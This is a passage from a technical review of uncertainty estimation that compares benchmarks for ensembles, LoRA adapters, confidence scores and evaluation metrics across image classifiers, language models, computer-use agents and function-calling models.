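If $B$ is close to zero, every blend of the two networks works about as well as the originals, and both networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that there is generally no barrier between image networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights.

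Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, confirmed this for ResNet-50 and measured the effect on accuracy. Ensembles of five networks from separate pretraining runs were more accurate than ensembles from a single checkpoint on all three of their main image tasks, by 0.17 to 2.42 percentage points. But networks can also differ usefully inside one basin. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues fine-tuned one network and then trained the others onward from it, the ensemble closed about 80% of the largest gap. Pushing the networks out of the basin made both the individual networks and the ensemble worse.

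*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) reports that image networks from the same basin repeat each other's mistakes more consistently than networks from different starting points. This supports the reasoning behind the explanation, but the evidence comes from images, where the fine-tuned ensembles worked.

The assumption of a single basin is doubtful for text. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined BERT classifiers that differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the last layer. Some pairs had high barriers between them, and the networks fell into distinct clusters. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, one cluster used grammar. The other relied on shared words, so it would tend to accept that "a cat scared a dog" follows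 from "a dog scared a cat". Networks in the two clusters could do similarly well on ordinary test sentences but very differently on sentences designed to expose the shortcut.

Juneja and colleagues' results show that text classifiers fine-tuned from one checkpoint do not always reach the same solution. However, they studied different tasks from CivilComments and Amazon and did not build ensembles.

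An ensemble needs members that predict differently, regardless of where their weights lie. The fall in NLL measures this directly, because averaging probabilities lowers NLL only when the members give the correct label different probabilities. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this fall the spread. On CivilComments it was 0.003, equivalent to two networks giving every correct label probabilities of 0.83 and 0.97. On iWildCam it was 0.446, equivalent to probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.12. So Seligmann and colleagues were right that the text networks' predictions stayed close, but a shared starting point alone doesn't explain it.

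Training may have contributed more than they allow. They rule it out as the cause because the networks went through similar numbers of weight updates, 84,000 on CivilComments and 97,000 on iWildCam. But the learning rate on iWildCam was three times higher, so the image networks could have moved about three and a half times as far from their starting point. The iWildCam networks also made 12 passes through their training data, compared with three for CivilComments. On FMoW and RxRx1 the networks made 50 and 90 passes, at a learning rate ten times that of the text tasks. Repeated passes tend to make a network overconfident, and the single image networks were much more overconfident than the text ones, so an ensemble had more to correct. A simple test would be to fine-tune DistilBERT for longer at a higher learning rate.

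Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the failure could be specific to DistilBERT, since they used it for both text tasks. In Plex, BatchEnsemble helped T5 on sentence pairs but an ordinary ensemble barely did, which makes a DistilBERT-specific failure less likely.

### Ensembles of adapted language models

Fine-tuning every weight of a large language model several times is expensive, so recent studies mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a small correction:

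$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, and together they contain about 66,000. An ensemble can share $W_0$ and store a separate correction for each member. If text ensembles do poorly because their members share a starting point, ensembles that share $W_0$ should do especially badly.

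Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide the best evidence that they lose diversity. They trained small language models together for a share $b/T$ of the run and then let them continue separately with the same remaining data in different orders. Compared with fully independent models, the share of the spread that was lost followed

$$\text{share lost}\approx0.857\left(\frac bT\right)^{0.445}$$

Separating halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread, and separating with a tenth of training left loses about 82%, although the second figure is an extrapolation. Pairs of LoRA models had a quarter to half the spread of fully trained pairs that separated at the same point. Raising the LoRA rank increased the spread, but even at a rank of half the network's width, it was less than half the fully trained pairs' spread.

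This supports the first half of Seligmann and colleagues' explanation, that a shared history reduces disagreement. But it covers continued training on the same kind of text, and fine-tuning introduces a new task, which may drive the members further apart. The formula also can't hold at the very end of training, because it predicts that models that never separate lose only 86% of their spread, when they must lose all of it.

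LoRA ensembles can be useful even with less spread among their members. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023), they were more accurate and better calibrated than a single LoRA model on multiple-choice questions, using a 13-billion-parameter language model. Ensembles of fine-tuned transformers can therefore help on text. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) also reports higher accuracy on commonsense questions after merging several LoRA corrections into one, but this result does not show whether calibration improved.

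The adapter itself may account for part of the calibration gain. In *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), a single model with LoRA was better calibrated than an ordinary ensemble of 16 in most experiments. The paper recommends keeping the rank low because high ranks can harm calibration. *POETS* (2026), which uses ensembles to guide the search for better answers, recommends the opposite. Raising the rank from 16 to 256 made the ensemble members more diverse, as did giving each member a different random weighting of the training examples. A rank chosen for good calibration may therefore work poorly for measuring disagreement.

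*Baszta* (2026), the recent study closest to CivilComments, describes a classifier that sorts Polish text into safety categories. Averaging several differently trained versions improved the probabilities on out-of-distribution text and the F1 score computed over all decisions together. It did not improve the F1 score that weights every category equally, because the weaker versions lowered it. On four further test sets, an ensemble of two versions matched the best single model on three and did worse on one.

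## One dataset, many uncertainty tasks

In *Baszta*, averaging several models improved one F1 score but not another on the same Polish text. So some of the weak agreement between images, text and medical data may come from using different scores.

Researchers use the word "uncertainty" for several tasks, which can require conflicting scores for the same photograph. Suppose a dog-breed classifier mistakes a blurred beagle for a foxhound. Its uncertainty should be high for error detection, because the answer is wrong, but low for detecting classes absent from the training data, because beagles were included. Now suppose a sharp photograph labeled "beagle" shows a beagle next to a poodle, and the model answers "beagle". Its uncertainty should be low for error detection, because the answer matches the label, but high for a test of label ambiguity, because human annotators would probably disagree.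 Calibration is measured on averages over many photographs, so it doesn't determine what the uncertainty should be for either one alone.

### Nineteen methods on the same photographs

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) measured how much this matters in practice. It compared 19 methods on 13 tasks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with five random seeds per method. Only 18 methods were compared on ImageNet because one was too unstable, and all of them started from the same kind of pretrained ResNet-50.

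Methods that make several predictions per image need a rule for turning them into one number. Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to 14 rules and used the best one, which is generous to those methods. They also chose learning rates by how well a method detected errors on validation images, so the settings may suit error detection better than the other tasks. These are the main ImageNet results:

| Task | Did well | Did badly |
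|---|---|---|
| Detecting corrupted images, level 2 of 5 | Mahalanobis | DDU |
| Detecting corrupted images, levels 4 and 5 | Ensembles | Mahalanobis, below the baseline |
| Matching annotators' disagreement | No clear leader | Mahalanobis |
| Detecting errors | Evidential methods | Mahalanobis |
| Accuracy when abstaining | Most methods, nearly level | Mahalanobis |
| Calibration (ECE) | Laplace, temperature scaling | |

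The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features $h$ lie from the nearest class average $\mu_c$, allowing for the usual spread $\Sigma$ around those averages:

$$u(x)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

It does this at several layers, and a small classifier learns how to weight each layer. That classifier trained on a mix of clean images and images with level-2 corruptions, the level used in the main detection test. No other method had this advantage. At level 3, ensembles overtook it, and at levels 4 and 5 it did worse than the deterministic baseline. Its lead seems to have come mostly from training on the test conditions. DDU, which also estimates how unusual an image's features are but didn't train on corrupted images, was the worst detector at level 2, with an AUROC of 0.675.

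For label ambiguity, nearly all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with annotator disagreement, but the Mahalanobis score was unrelated to it. Mucsányi and colleagues consider this a strength because the score could complement one that responds to ambiguous labels.

Most methods were within 0.014 AUROC of the baseline on error detection. The exceptions were two evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities directly. They detected errors considerably better but classified images less accurately. When methods were scored on accuracy after abstaining on doubtful images, these two were no longer ahead. Temperature scaling and Laplace detected errors no better than the baseline but were much better calibrated.

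Mucsányi and colleagues found only moderate correlations between most tasks when they measured performance across all methods. Detection of corrupted images hardly correlated with the rest. Two versions of the abstention score also ranked the methods quite differently, although both are meant to remove the effect of accuracy, so calling a metric "adjusted for accuracy" does not describe it sufficiently. rAULC had a correlation of 0.98 with error detection, while E-AURC stayed close to the uncorrected score.

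Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts didn't yield a separate measure for each task. For all 12 methods that allow the split, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on ImageNet. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. This weakens the case for producing many predictions to get the split. However, the best evidence for doing so would need a direct measure of epistemic uncertainty, which nobody has, so detecting corrupted images serves as a stand-in.

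### The same tasks on CIFAR-10

Mucsányi and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, so the score can stay fixed while the dataset changes. These are rank correlations between the two datasets for six of the 13 metrics:

| Metric | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Calibration (ECE) | 0.61 |
| Accuracy when abstaining | 0.53 |
| Error detection | 0.52 |
| Detection of corrupted images | 0.37 |
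| Accuracy | 0.22 |
| Label ambiguity | 0.08 |

All 13 correlations are positive and average 0.38, but nine are below 0.5. The best method also differs in nine of the 13 cases. So the order of the methods changes substantially even when the metric has the same name and formula.

The figure for label ambiguity may be somewhat unreliable. Annotators labelled the two datasets under somewhat different procedures, so the "true" ambiguity may not mean the same thing on both. The CIFAR-10 models are also Wide ResNets trained mostly from scratch, while the ImageNet models were pretrained. And where most methods are within 0.014 of the baseline, small random differences can change their ranking.

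Robustness to corruption differed more clearly between ImageNet and CIFAR-10. As corruption increased on ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25%, but the typical method's ability to detect its errors hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and error detection deteriorated together. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied training images may explain the difference, though pretraining and network type could also contribute.

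### FD-Shifts and the risk-coverage curve

Researchers in error detection, OOD detection and selective prediction often promise a warning before a classifier fails. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that these researchers rarely test their methods against one another. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, compares 12 confidence scores on convolutional networks and nine on a pretrained vision transformer. The six training sets include wildlife photographs and the Camelyon17 tissue slides. The test images may resemble the training images, be artificially corrupted, come from a new source such as an unseen hospital, or belong to classes absent from training.

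Jaeger and colleagues wanted one number that reflects both how often a classifier fails and how well its confidence exposes the failures. They chose the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Sort the $n$ test cases from most to least confident, and let $\ell_j$ be 1 if the $j$-th answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

$$\text{AURC}\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1i\sum_{j=1}^{i}\ell_j$$

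*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average error rate over evenly spaced levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. If five answers, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rates as coverage increases are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the AURC is about 0.20.

None of the scores from the literature beat the plain softmax confidence, with or without dropout, across the whole range of tests. Jaeger and colleagues report that these two simple scores were best or close to best on familiar images and under every covariate shift. Only for foreign classes, mainly ones that look very different, did specialized OOD scores do better. That is a sobering result for the field, although "close to best" is a little generous on the tissue slides. Here are six of the scores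 there, with AURC multiplied by 1,000 and ranks among the six in brackets:

| Confidence score | AURC: training hospitals | AURC: new hospital | Accuracy: training hospitals | Accuracy: new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 10.1 (5) | 143 (2) | 94.0 | 73.9 |
| Softmax with dropout | 6.9 (4) | 151 (3) | 95.2 | 73.6 |
| ConfidNet | 5.0 (3) | 132 (1) | 94.0 | 73.9 |
| Deep Gamblers, abstention output | 4.1 (1) | 218 (4) | 96.3 | 69.5 |
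| Deep Gamblers, softmax with dropout | 4.3 (2) | 273 (5) | 96.5 | 65.2 |
| DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence | 33.8 (6) | 282 (6) | 89.7 | 66.9 |

ConfidNet adds a component to a trained classifier to estimate the probability of the true class. It beat the softmax score at both the training hospitals and the new one. Deep Gamblers, which trains the classifier with an extra "abstain" option, led at the training hospitals but fell behind at the new one, where its classifiers were less accurate. The rank correlation between the two AURC columns is only 0.09. Some of this may have little to do with confidence scores, since Seligmann and colleagues traced much of the loss of accuracy on Camelyon17 to batch normalization, which ResNet-50 also uses.

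### Two scores from one network

The clearest evidence that the task matters comes from cases where even the network stays the same. Jaeger and colleagues tested both the softmax confidence and the largest logit. Two-class logits of 2 and 0 give a softmax confidence of 0.88, and so do logits of 12 and 10, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. The largest logit is 12 rather than 2 for the second pair, which may indicate stronger familiar features.

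On CIFAR-10, both scores came from the same networks, so they had the same accuracy. The softmax was better at detecting the networks' own errors, with an AUROC of 0.937 compared with 0.926. The largest logit was better at detecting foreign images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with an AUROC of 0.985 compared with 0.969. The gaps are small, but differences in training can't explain them.

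In other comparisons, a method changes the classifier as well as the confidence score. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet ranked first of 12 by error-detection AUROC (0.889) and dropout ranked third (0.875). Dropout ranked second by AURC and ConfidNet sixth, because dropout also raised accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5%. The original ConfidNet paper had reported that ConfidNet beat dropout on this dataset. Jaeger and colleagues found the same using that paper's metric, but a user of the dropout model would face fewer undetected mistakes.

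AURC has a flaw of its own, which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) points out. It gives excessive weight to the most confident errors. With ten cases and one error, moving the error from second place to first raises AURC by 0.1, while moving it from last to second-to-last raises it by about 0.01. The paper proposes a variant, AUGRC, which divides the number of undetected errors by all cases, including those on which the model abstains. Every such move then costs the same 0.01. It is the same idea as the retention curve in Shifts, applied to right and wrong answers. AUGRC also splits neatly into two parts. With $a$ for accuracy and $A$ for the error-detection AUROC,

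$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-A)\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

AUGRC is the chance that, for two test cases drawn at random, the model gets the first wrong and is more confident about it than about the second. The first term covers pairs in which the second answer is right. The second term covers pairs in which both answers are wrong, so the model is equally likely to be more confident about either one.

For CIFAR-100, the published averages give roughly $0.022+0.036=0.057$ for ConfidNet after rounding, and $0.023+0.030=0.053$ for dropout. Compared with dropout, ConfidNet's better ordering lowers the first term by 0.001, but its lower accuracy raises the second by 0.006.

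Numerical precision can affect results more than the choice of method. With logits in the usual 32-bit format, the computer can round confidences very close to 1 to exactly 1, which loses their order. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this reduced the softmax score's error-detection AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. The nine scores in the 64-bit comparison range from 0.904 to 0.960, so rounding alone would put the plain softmax below all of them. Rounding affects more accurate networks more because more of their confidences are near 1. A comparison between a small network and a large pretrained one could therefore suggest that gains fail to transfer when the difference is only due to rounding.

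### Regression metrics that disagree

There is no standard calibration score for models that predict a number instead of a class. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 metrics on 26 datasets, some real, some synthetic and some with deliberate miscalibration. The metrics often gave conflicting results for the same recalibrated predictions, and some led to opposite conclusions about whether recalibration had helped. A researcher could therefore pick whichever metric makes a new method look successful.

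One of the metrics, the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), shows how a single setting can decide the outcome. It judges prediction intervals by their average width $W$, as a share of the target's range, and by the share $C$ of true values that fall inside. With $\lambda$ for the intended coverage, the score is $W$ if $C\ge\lambda$, and otherwise

$$\text{CWC}=W\bigl(1+e^{\eta(\lambda-C)}\bigr)$$

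Lower scores are better, and the user chooses $\eta$, which sets the penalty for covering too few true values. Suppose two weather models aim for 95% coverage. Model A's intervals span 20% of the temperature range and cover 94% of the true values. Model B's span 50% and cover 95%. B scores 0.50 with either setting of $\eta$ used here, while A scores 0.42 with $\eta=10$ and 0.53 with $\eta=50$. The ranking reverses even though the data, the predictions and the name of the metric stay the same.

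Wibbeke and colleagues consider CWC and the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), which compares predicted with actual error sizes within bins, the most dependable. They note that an earlier comparison of four metrics on four synthetic datasets favored a different metric. Their choice rests partly on the view that good metrics should rank datasets in a similar order. This is reasonable for metrics meant to measure the same thing. But several of the 13, such as the negative log-likelihood, also reward accurate predictions, so they can legitimately disagree with a pure calibration score, as the Brier score and ECE do in classification.

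### Distributions, sets and the probly benchmark

Disagreement may also come from the form in which a method expresses uncertainty. An ensemble can average its members' probabilities or keep a set of plausible probabilities, called a credal set. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compares both forms, along with evidential and calibration methods, in one code library. Its main tests use a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with results averaged over three runs.

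A single ordinary model was highly competitive in selective prediction, but deep ensembles and some credal methods clearly beat it at detecting images that look very different from the training data. Methods that represent uncertainty with an average and methods that use a set were both among the best on each task, so the choice between them seems to matter less than the underlying networks.

Evidential methods did poorly on both tasks, although Mucsányi and colleagues had found them best at detecting errors with the same type of network on the same dataset. Much of this apparent conflict comes from a change of metric. Hofman and colleagues scored selective prediction by accuracy on the remaining images, which depends on how accurate the classifier is. Evidential methods had also lost their lead in the earlier study under that kind of score.

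In the third task, active learning, no method on the two tabular datasets beat an ordinary network trained with labels for the cases where its top two classes were closest. Most didn't beat the same network trained on randomly chosen examples. On CIFAR-10, ensembles clearly did better than the ordinary network, mainly because they were stronger classifiers. Even with random examples, they matched the ordinary network's best strategy. Hofman and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from one dataset or one type of data.

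They also compared four kinds of conformal prediction on datasets where several annotators labelled each case. On one of these, *micebone*, all four gave sets of labels that contained the right one about 90% of the time, as intended. A stricter test checks whether this holds for each image separately, judged by the annotators' votes. The method that passed most often (79% of images) had the largest sets, with 1.82 labels on average, and the one that passed least often (74%) had the smallest, with 1.46. Across all four methods, those with larger sets passed more often, though three of the four are within each other's error bars.

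### Telling a change of score from a change of data

The FD-Shifts results include rankings of the same 12 scores on several datasets and tasks, which allows a rough comparison of the two effects. The rank correlations below are calculated from those published rankings, and all use AUROC on convolutional networks. "Small images" means CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photos, and the foreign images come from Tiny ImageNet.

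| What changes | What stays the same | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset, among the small images | Error detection | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| Dataset, from small images to wildlife or tissue | Error detection | 0.22 to 0.52 |
| Dataset, from wildlife to tissue | Error detection | 0.01 |
| Task, from own errors to foreign images | Each set of small images | −0.51 to −0.12 |

On small images, changing the task altered the rankings far more than changing the dataset. Rankings for error detection on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers had a correlation of 0.78. When error detection on CIFAR-10 is compared with foreign-image detection on house numbers, the correlation is −0.76. Someone comparing two papers that differ in both task and dataset could therefore wrongly attribute the reversal to the dataset.

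A change of task can't be the whole explanation, because in the wildlife and tissue results the order changed almost completely even though the task was always error detection. These figures are only approximate, since eight of the 12 scores come from two ways of training a network, with and without special attention to dropout. Still, like the moderate correlations between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they show a real effect of the dataset, or at least of the dataset together with its network.

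A researcher who has saved the predictions can separate the effect of the score from the effect of the dataset by computing both scores on both datasets. If the two scores rank the methods differently on the first dataset, the second dataset isn't needed to explain the change. If the ranking under each score changes between datasets, the choice of score alone can't explain it. Each score should be computed on both datasets with the same settings, the same kind of foreign images or human labels, and enough numerical precision.

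Differences in AURC can also reflect accuracy as well as the quality of the confidence. With the vision transformer, dropout performed very well on tissue from the training hospitals but very poorly at the new one, where its AURC was 0.304, compared with 0.063 for the plain softmax. Its accuracy there was 60.5%, compared with 83.4%. Putting the published averages into the AUGRC formula gives 0.163 for dropout and 0.043 for softmax. Swapping only the accuracies, or only the AUROCs, between the two methods shows that accuracy accounts for roughly 70% to 85% of this gap. The dropout version was also trained with a higher learning rate.

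These checks give mixed results for the earlier studies. RETINA's reversal on Indian photographs was partly due to the metric. The near-zero agreement between images and text in Seligmann and colleagues' study is harder to attribute to the metric, because they used negative log-likelihood for both. But that score combines accuracy with calibration, so a difference in either may have changed the order.

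## Language, vision-language and agent models, 2023 to 2026

Nearly all the models compared so far, including the fine-tuned text classifiers, choose from a fixed list of classes. Seligmann and colleagues could use negative log-likelihood for both photographs and product reviews because every input had one true class. A language model that writes its answer instead produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. The same answer can also be worded in many ways, and someone has to decide whether each response is right.

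Training five copies of a large language model is rarely practical, so most researchers compute an uncertainty score from the output or internal activations of a single trained model. Earlier rankings of ensembles, SNGP and variational inference are therefore little help in choosing among these scores.

### Four ways to score a written answer

The simplest score is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. The model assigns each token $y_l$ a probability given the question $x$ and the tokens before it. The product over all $L$ tokens is the sequence probability:

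$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x)$$

Long answers get low probabilities even when every token is likely. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.60 and a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.006. Some scores instead average the log probabilities of the tokens, which corrects for length but can hide one doubtful token, such as the year in a long sentence.

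Sequence probability also treats a choice between two wordings as uncertainty. Semantic entropy tries to avoid this. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. A second model compares the answers and groups two of them together if each implies the other. With $p(c)$ for the share of answers in group $c$, the score is

$$H=-\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

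Suppose a model answers a question about a price ten times, giving "10 cents" four times, "ten cents" four times and "5 cents" twice. The answers have an entropy of 1.52 bits when grouped by exact wording and 0.72 bits when grouped by meaning. If the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, the entropy is zero, so the score does not detect consistent mistakes.

Researchers can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right and use the number it writes as the confidence score. In a variant called P(True), the model reads its own answer and labels it true or false, and the score is the probability it assigns to the token "True".

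A probe uses the model's internal activations. Researchers collect answers that they know to be right or wrong, save the vector of activations $h$ behind each one, and train a small classifier on these vectors. The simplest is logistic regression, with learned weights $w$ and $b$:

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

A probe needs labelled examples and access to the activations, which commercial services usually withhold.

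In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) order these sources by how much information they carry, from activations through token probabilities to meanings. In one example, a small model's sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong result, so the entropy over meanings was low, but its activations still showed signs of uncertainty. On an opinion question, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings of the same view, so grouping by meaning worked better.

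### Judging whether an answer is right

Many studies have judged answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording an answer shares with a reference answer. A wrong answer can score highly, since "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" share nearly all their words. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) criticise such measures for this reason in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. They also object that researchers pick an arbitrary cut-off above which an answer counts as right, so results from different papers aren't comparable. Liang and colleagues add that papers often don't state how they decide whether an answer is correct.

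A language model can act as the judge instead. Vashurin and colleagues had GPT-4 check individual claims in biographies and compared its labels with human ones. The labels matched for 98% of the English claims and 89% of the Arabic, Russian and Chinese claims.

Even a judge error rate of about 10% can substantially lower the measured AUROC of an uncertainty score. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and that an ideal uncertainty score ranks every wrong answer above every right one. If a judge mislabels one answer in ten at random, 26% of all answers are labelled "wrong", but only about 69% of those really are. The measured AUROC of the ideal score then falls from 1 to 0.83.

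Random mistakes in judging answers pull the results of all uncertainty scores towards 0.5, which shrinks the differences between them, while systematic mistakes can change their ranking. For example, a judge that tends to mark short answers correct inflates the results of any score that tracks length, such as sequence probability.

### LM-Polygraph and the effect of answer length

*LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced a code library that gathered uncertainty scores for generated text into one framework, much as Uncertainty Baselines had done for classifiers. The 2024 benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues builds on this library and covers eleven tasks. Seven are datasets for question answering, school mathematics, translation and summarization, and the other four are the biography checks, each in a different language.

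For the seven datasets, the main metric is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). The evaluator discards the most uncertain answers step by step and plots the average quality of the rest. PRR compares the area under this curve with the areas for random discarding and for an oracle that always discards the worst answer first:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

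A perfect uncertainty score gets 1 and a useless one gets about 0. The curve uses the quality ratings directly, so no cut-off for correctness is needed.

No uncertainty score was best in every test. Plain sequence probability was among the best on multiple-choice questions, although many earlier papers had left it out of their comparisons. P(True) was mostly no better than random for the two models with available token probabilities, which had 7 and 12 billion parameters. In tests that used only the models' written output, stated confidence did poorly on open-ended questions but was the best score on multiple-choice ones.

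Answer length explains part of this pattern. The table shows PRR for five scores, averaged over the seven datasets and the same two models. Claim-conditioned probability depends on whether the most likely alternative tokens would change the meaning of the answer. The degree matrix score measures how strongly sampled answers support one another.

| Score | 1–2 characters | 25–85 characters | 211–1,000 characters |
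|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Degree matrix | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

Sequence probability falls from first to fourth of these five scores as answers get longer, while the degree matrix score barely changes. Vashurin and colleagues report results by answer length for 31 scores. The rank correlation between the scores' results on the shortest and longest answers, calculated from those figures, is 0.59.

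The apparent agreement comes from scores that do badly at every length. Among the 22 scores with a PRR of at least 0.5 on the shortest answers, the correlation is about zero. Selecting scores by their short-answer results lowers the correlation somewhat by itself, and the task changes along with the length. Still, for these 22 scores, performance on short answers is almost no help in choosing one for long answers.

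Later studies still use this protocol. *GUT* (2026) compares 45 scores by PRR and two other metrics. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares scores on question answering, mathematics and programming, where unit tests can check whether the code works.

### Computer-use agents: 27 scores in 16 settings

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of rank transfer for this generation of models. A computer-use agent receives a screenshot and an instruction, such as opening a menu, and returns the coordinates of a click. A click is correct if it lands inside the target's box, so scoring requires no judge. A wrong click can trigger an unwanted action, so there is good reason to withhold doubtful ones.

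They applied 27 scores to four vision-language models with downloadable weights on four datasets of screenshots, giving 16 settings. In each setting they ranked the scores by AUROC for detecting wrong clicks, then computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings for each of the 120 pairs of settings. The mean correlation was 0.705 and the highest was 0.969.

They also tested three commercial models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on the same datasets. These models can be accessed only through an interface that hides token probabilities and activations, so only eight of the scores were available. The table groups the results by what changed. The figures for changing both model and dataset, and for changing only the dataset with a commercial model, are calculated from the published results.

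| What changes | Scores | Pairs | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset, same open model | 27 | 24 | 0.79 |
| Open model, same dataset | 27 | 24 | 0.69 |
| Open model and dataset | 27 | 72 | 0.68 |
| Dataset, same commercial model | 8 | 18 | 0.19 |
| Any two commercial settings | 8 | 66 | 0.13 |
| From the largest open model to a commercial one | 8 | 12 | 0.08 |

Rankings carried over best when the open model stayed the same and only the screenshots changed. Transfer from the largest open model to the commercial ones was indistinguishable from zero, with individual correlations ranging from −0.76 to 0.88. Kumar and colleagues advise users of commercial models to rank the scores again on their own data.

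Keeping the model fixed helped much less with the commercial models. For Gemini, the rankings on three datasets correlated with one another at 0.90 or above, but all three correlated negatively with the ranking on the fourth. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.966 on one of the three datasets and 0.636 on the fourth.

The correlation drops from about 0.7 to about 0.1 partly because the set of scores changes along with the models. Probes and related activation-based scores came first in 13 of the 16 open settings, while plain Mahalanobis distance, which also uses activations, was below chance in several. Scores that are consistently strong or consistently weak raise the correlation, and neither kind is available through the commercial interfaces. Computing the open models' correlations on the same eight scores would give a fairer comparison.

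### Why a stable ranking doesn't mean a reliable number

A correlation of 0.79 means that the choice of score carries over between datasets, but the risk that goes with a given value may not. Suppose a value of 0.7 goes with a 10% risk of a wrong click on one dataset and a 60% risk on another. If higher values still mean higher risk on both, the score can have the same AUROC and keep its rank among the scores. But an engineer who reused the first dataset's cut-off of 0.7 on the second would approve clicks with a risk of up to 60%, six times the intended limit.

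Differences of this size are plausible, since the open models' accuracy ranged from 15% to 96% across the 16 settings. Kumar and colleagues also measured calibration after fitting a curve that converts each score into a probability. Probes and distance-based scores generally ranked errors best, yet on one dataset several of them had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.40.

Kumar and colleagues trained new probes for each setting on 20% of the examples and tested them on the rest. The evidence therefore supports training a probe on one's own data, but it doesn't show that a probe trained on one set of screenshots works on another.

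Even within one setting, the best score depends on the purpose. In 14 of the 16 open settings, the score that best separated right from wrong clicks was not the best at ranking wrong clicks by their distance from the target.

### Function calls and long scientific answers

Agents also act by calling functions, for example to transfer money or delete a file. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested eight language models on requests of this kind. A program parses each call and compares its structure with the reference call. These are mean AUROC values for detecting wrong calls:

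| Score | One function, one call | Several calls to one function | All four tasks mixed | Mixed, plus requests no function can meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Average over tokens | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Number of tokens | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

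Sequence probability generally did best, though often by less than the typical standard error for a single model. Semantic entropy required ten extra answers per request and had no clear advantage. A function call has few equivalent wordings apart from extra spaces or a different order of arguments, so grouping answers by meaning probably helps less than it does in ordinary prose. When Ye and colleagues grouped calls by their parsed structure, the uncertainty scores that use several samples performed better.

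The mixed column matters for a system that uses one cut-off for all tasks. Averaging over tokens nearly matches sequence probability on single tasks but falls behind when the tasks are mixed, because AUROC then also compares easy requests from one task with hard ones from another. Averaging the AUROC values from separate tasks would not show this gap. Ye and colleagues included the number of tokens as a control, and it reached an AUROC of 0.61 on the mixture, so a small part of the apparent skill there may come from length.

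Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, reached a very different conclusion about token probabilities. They collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models. Average response length ranged from 286 to 2,403 tokens across datasets. They used only questions with a definite option or number as the answer, so that a judge's errors would not affect the results.

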